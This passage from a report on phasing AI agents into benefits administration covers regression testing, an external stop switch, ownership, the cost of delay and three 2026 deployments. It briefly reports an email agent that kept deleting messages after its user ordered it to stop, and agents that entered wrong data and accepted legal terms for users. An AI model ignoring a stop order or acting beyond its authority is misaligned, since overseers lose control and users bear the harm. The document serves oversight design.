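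The Government of Canada also asks departments to reassess an agent whenever its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, or when the law changes. Repeating the full test after every small change would take too long, but the office can keep a set of 300 past letters with verified answers and run the old and new versions of the agent on them in a test copy.

The office should look at every difference between the old and new versions of the agent instead of only counting errors. Because an agent's output is partly random, the office first runs the old version twice to see how much its output varies. If those two runs differ on 6 letters and the new version differs from the old one on 25, the change has probably affected how the agent handles some type of letter, and a caseworker should read all 25.

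When the model changes, the agent should also go back one stage until it passes that stage's exit test again. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available. Otherwise the office may learn of a new model only from its errors and have no earlier version to restore.

### A stop switch outside the agent

When something goes wrong, the office must be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. Summer Yue's email agent kept deleting messages after she ordered it to stop, because the model treated the order as just more text. A real stop switch makes the policy engine refuse every call from the agent and cancels its credentials. The Government of Canada also wants the switch to be outside the agent and to come with a recovery plan.

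The office needs to be able to stop one agent, one type of action or everything. If an agent is getting debts wrong, caseworkers can block its actions on debts and still let it draft letters. A stop should also hold proposals already in the queue and any action the software has scheduled for later. Payments that a reviewer has properly checked should still go out, or claimants will go without money because of a fault that had nothing to do with them.

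Any caseworker should be able to use the switch without asking permission or being blamed for a false alarm. Restarting the agent should require two people, one of them its owner. Stopping the agent unnecessarily for an hour delays some letters, but at 10,000 actions a month it takes about one action every minute of the working day, so it may take another 30 if a caseworker has to spend half an hour looking for a manager.

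The office should practise this every few months and time it. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026), more than half of US federal agencies are planning to pilot agents, but fewer than a third have a documented kill-switch procedure.

The agent also has to stop when its owner leaves, unless someone else takes over. The Government of Canada applies this rule even to agents that staff set up for their own use. The most reliable method is to link the register of agents to the personnel system. On Helen Marsh's last day, the agent's key then stops working unless a new owner has signed for it.

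Marsh's successor should read the list of permissions and approve each one again. A named deputy covers her holidays and illness, so that the agent does not stop each time she is away. When the office no longer needs an agent, it should delete the agent's keys and permissions but keep its logs.

### The case against going slowly

Caution can also harm people, because while the office spends a year on its stages, they wait for money that an agent could have paid them in a day. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* reports that 17 million Americans lost their health cover for procedural reasons, such as problems with paperwork, during the review of Medicaid cases after the pandemic. It adds that agencies are short of staff, with nearly 400 vacancies in Pennsylvania's human services department alone. A report covered in Levinson's *Four ways agencies can enhance their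 public benefit infrastructure* (2026) also finds that public benefit systems are under-delivering.

Propel makes software for people on benefits, so it has an interest in faster adoption, but it also gives evidence for caution. It tested leading agents on food assistance applications and found that they entered incorrect information and agreed to legal terms on the user's behalf. Propel also says that in 2015 the tax software TurboTax began submitting food assistance applications without coordinating with the states. Some contained only symbols, and the company shut the service down, leaving many families uninformed.

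A second objection is that critics of automation compare agents with perfect officials. Suppose the first stage shows that caseworkers get 3% of changes wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong. If caseworkers continue to handle 10,000 changes a month alone, they will make 200 more errors each month than the agent would have made.

This is a good argument for moving quickly through the early stages, but not for skipping the later ones. If reviewers at the gate catch 60% of the agent's errors, 40 changes in 10,000 are wrong, compared with 300 for caseworkers alone and 100 for the agent alone. Most of the improvement comes when the agent starts to work behind a gate. Removing the gate saves money and time but lets more errors through.

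The objection about delay is harder to answer, and its strength depends on which action is delayed. Suppose 4,000 back payments are queued for review and will wait another three weeks. Each week of delay costs a claimant £15 in interest and late fees. The agent gets 1% of the payments wrong, each wrong payment costs £700, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors at £3.50 per review. The office could leave the queue as it is, borrow 20 caseworkers to clear it in three days, or release the payments without review.

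| Choice | Waiting | Review | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the queue | £180,000 | £14,000 | £11,200 | About £205,000 |
| Borrow caseworkers | £13,000 | £14,000 | £11,200 | About £38,000 |
| Release without review | £0 | £0 | £28,000 | About £28,000 |

The critics are right that leaving the queue is the worst choice, and on these figures they are also right that the office should release the payments without review. But the result changes if the agent's error rate is above about 1.6%, or if there is a one-in-twenty chance that a shared fault has spoiled a tenth of the payments, because that adds another £14,000. An office that has not yet checked 300 payments cannot rule out either possibility.

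To decide between the two sides, the office therefore needs to know how long people wait and how waiting harms them, how often the agent and the staff are wrong, how many errors reviewers catch, and how far a shared fault could spread before someone noticed. The first stage supplies most of these figures. If they support moving faster, and the law allows it, the office could release small payments from the backlog under strict limits while it recruits reviewers. The case for speed barely applies to debts, because a claimant loses nothing when the office is slow to ask her for money.

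The third objection is that pilots can go on indefinitely. A pilot that handles 100 letters a month would need two and a half years to reach 3,000 cases, and by then the supplier would have replaced the model several times. Each stage should have an end date, on which the office widens the agent's authority, narrows it or closes the project. The office should also set a monthly volume high enough to give it the evidence for that decision by the end date.

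Small organisations may be unable to do all of this. Cressman (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, a guide for US state and local agencies, accepts that early projects and small teams may not meet every goal. The guide advises them to address the agent's main risks first, record what they have left undone and why, and plan to close the gaps as the agent matures. The sensible way for a small benefits office to reduce the work is to stop at an earlier stage, because an agent that only drafts letters needs far less testing than one that raises debts.

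### Three deployments in 2026

Worcestershire County Council in England uses an agent to check the documents sent with bus pass applications. The agent flags wrong photographs, dates of birth and proofs of address, and a person reviews each application before the final decision. In its first eight months, the agent helped process almost 2,500 applications and checked nearly 7,500 documents, finding hundreds of problems that could have caused delays, according to *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications* (Lepone, 2026).

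This is close to the drafting stage, and bus passes are a sensible place to begin because mistakes are usually easy to correct. The figures measure how much work the agent did but not how often it was wrong. If council staff had redone all 2,500 applications and found no mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.12%. Outsiders cannot calculate a bound without a count of missed problems and false alarms.

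**WTW**, which administers benefits for employers, has gone further. Its agents pass employees' benefit choices to the outside firms that set up the cover. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Run WTW's Benefits Machine. Humans Still Sign Off* (2026) reports that the agents work across 160 of these firms and more than 20 clients, and have saved tens of thousands of staff hours. Human analysts keep final control over decisions on eligibility and cover.

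The company therefore seems to have put different actions at different stages, with agents doing the transfers and people making the decisions. But transfers can also do harm, because if an agent sends an insurer the wrong choice for an employee, she may find out only when she needs treatment. The hours saved don't show how often this happens, so an office considering a similar system should ask for a sample of transfers that has been checked for errors.

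**The UK government** is at a much earlier stage with an agent that would deal with public services for people, for example by filling in forms and booking appointments. Its *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* describes a plan called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". The first trials concern jobs and skills, and an evaluation comes before each further stage. A national rollout could begin in late 2027 if all the trials succeed. Anthropic, which is working with the government on the pilot, describes the same phased approach and says users can opt out at any time.

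The published test results so far come from GOV.UK Chat, a related assistant that answers questions but does not act. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 641 people asked it 2,670 questions over four weeks in the latest trial. For a trial on the web, the team scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand. That is enough to put a useful bound on how often the answers are wrong. It is only weak evidence about an agent that fills in forms, because someone who gets a wrong answer can still check it before acting, but may not learn of an agent's mistake until after it has submitted the form.
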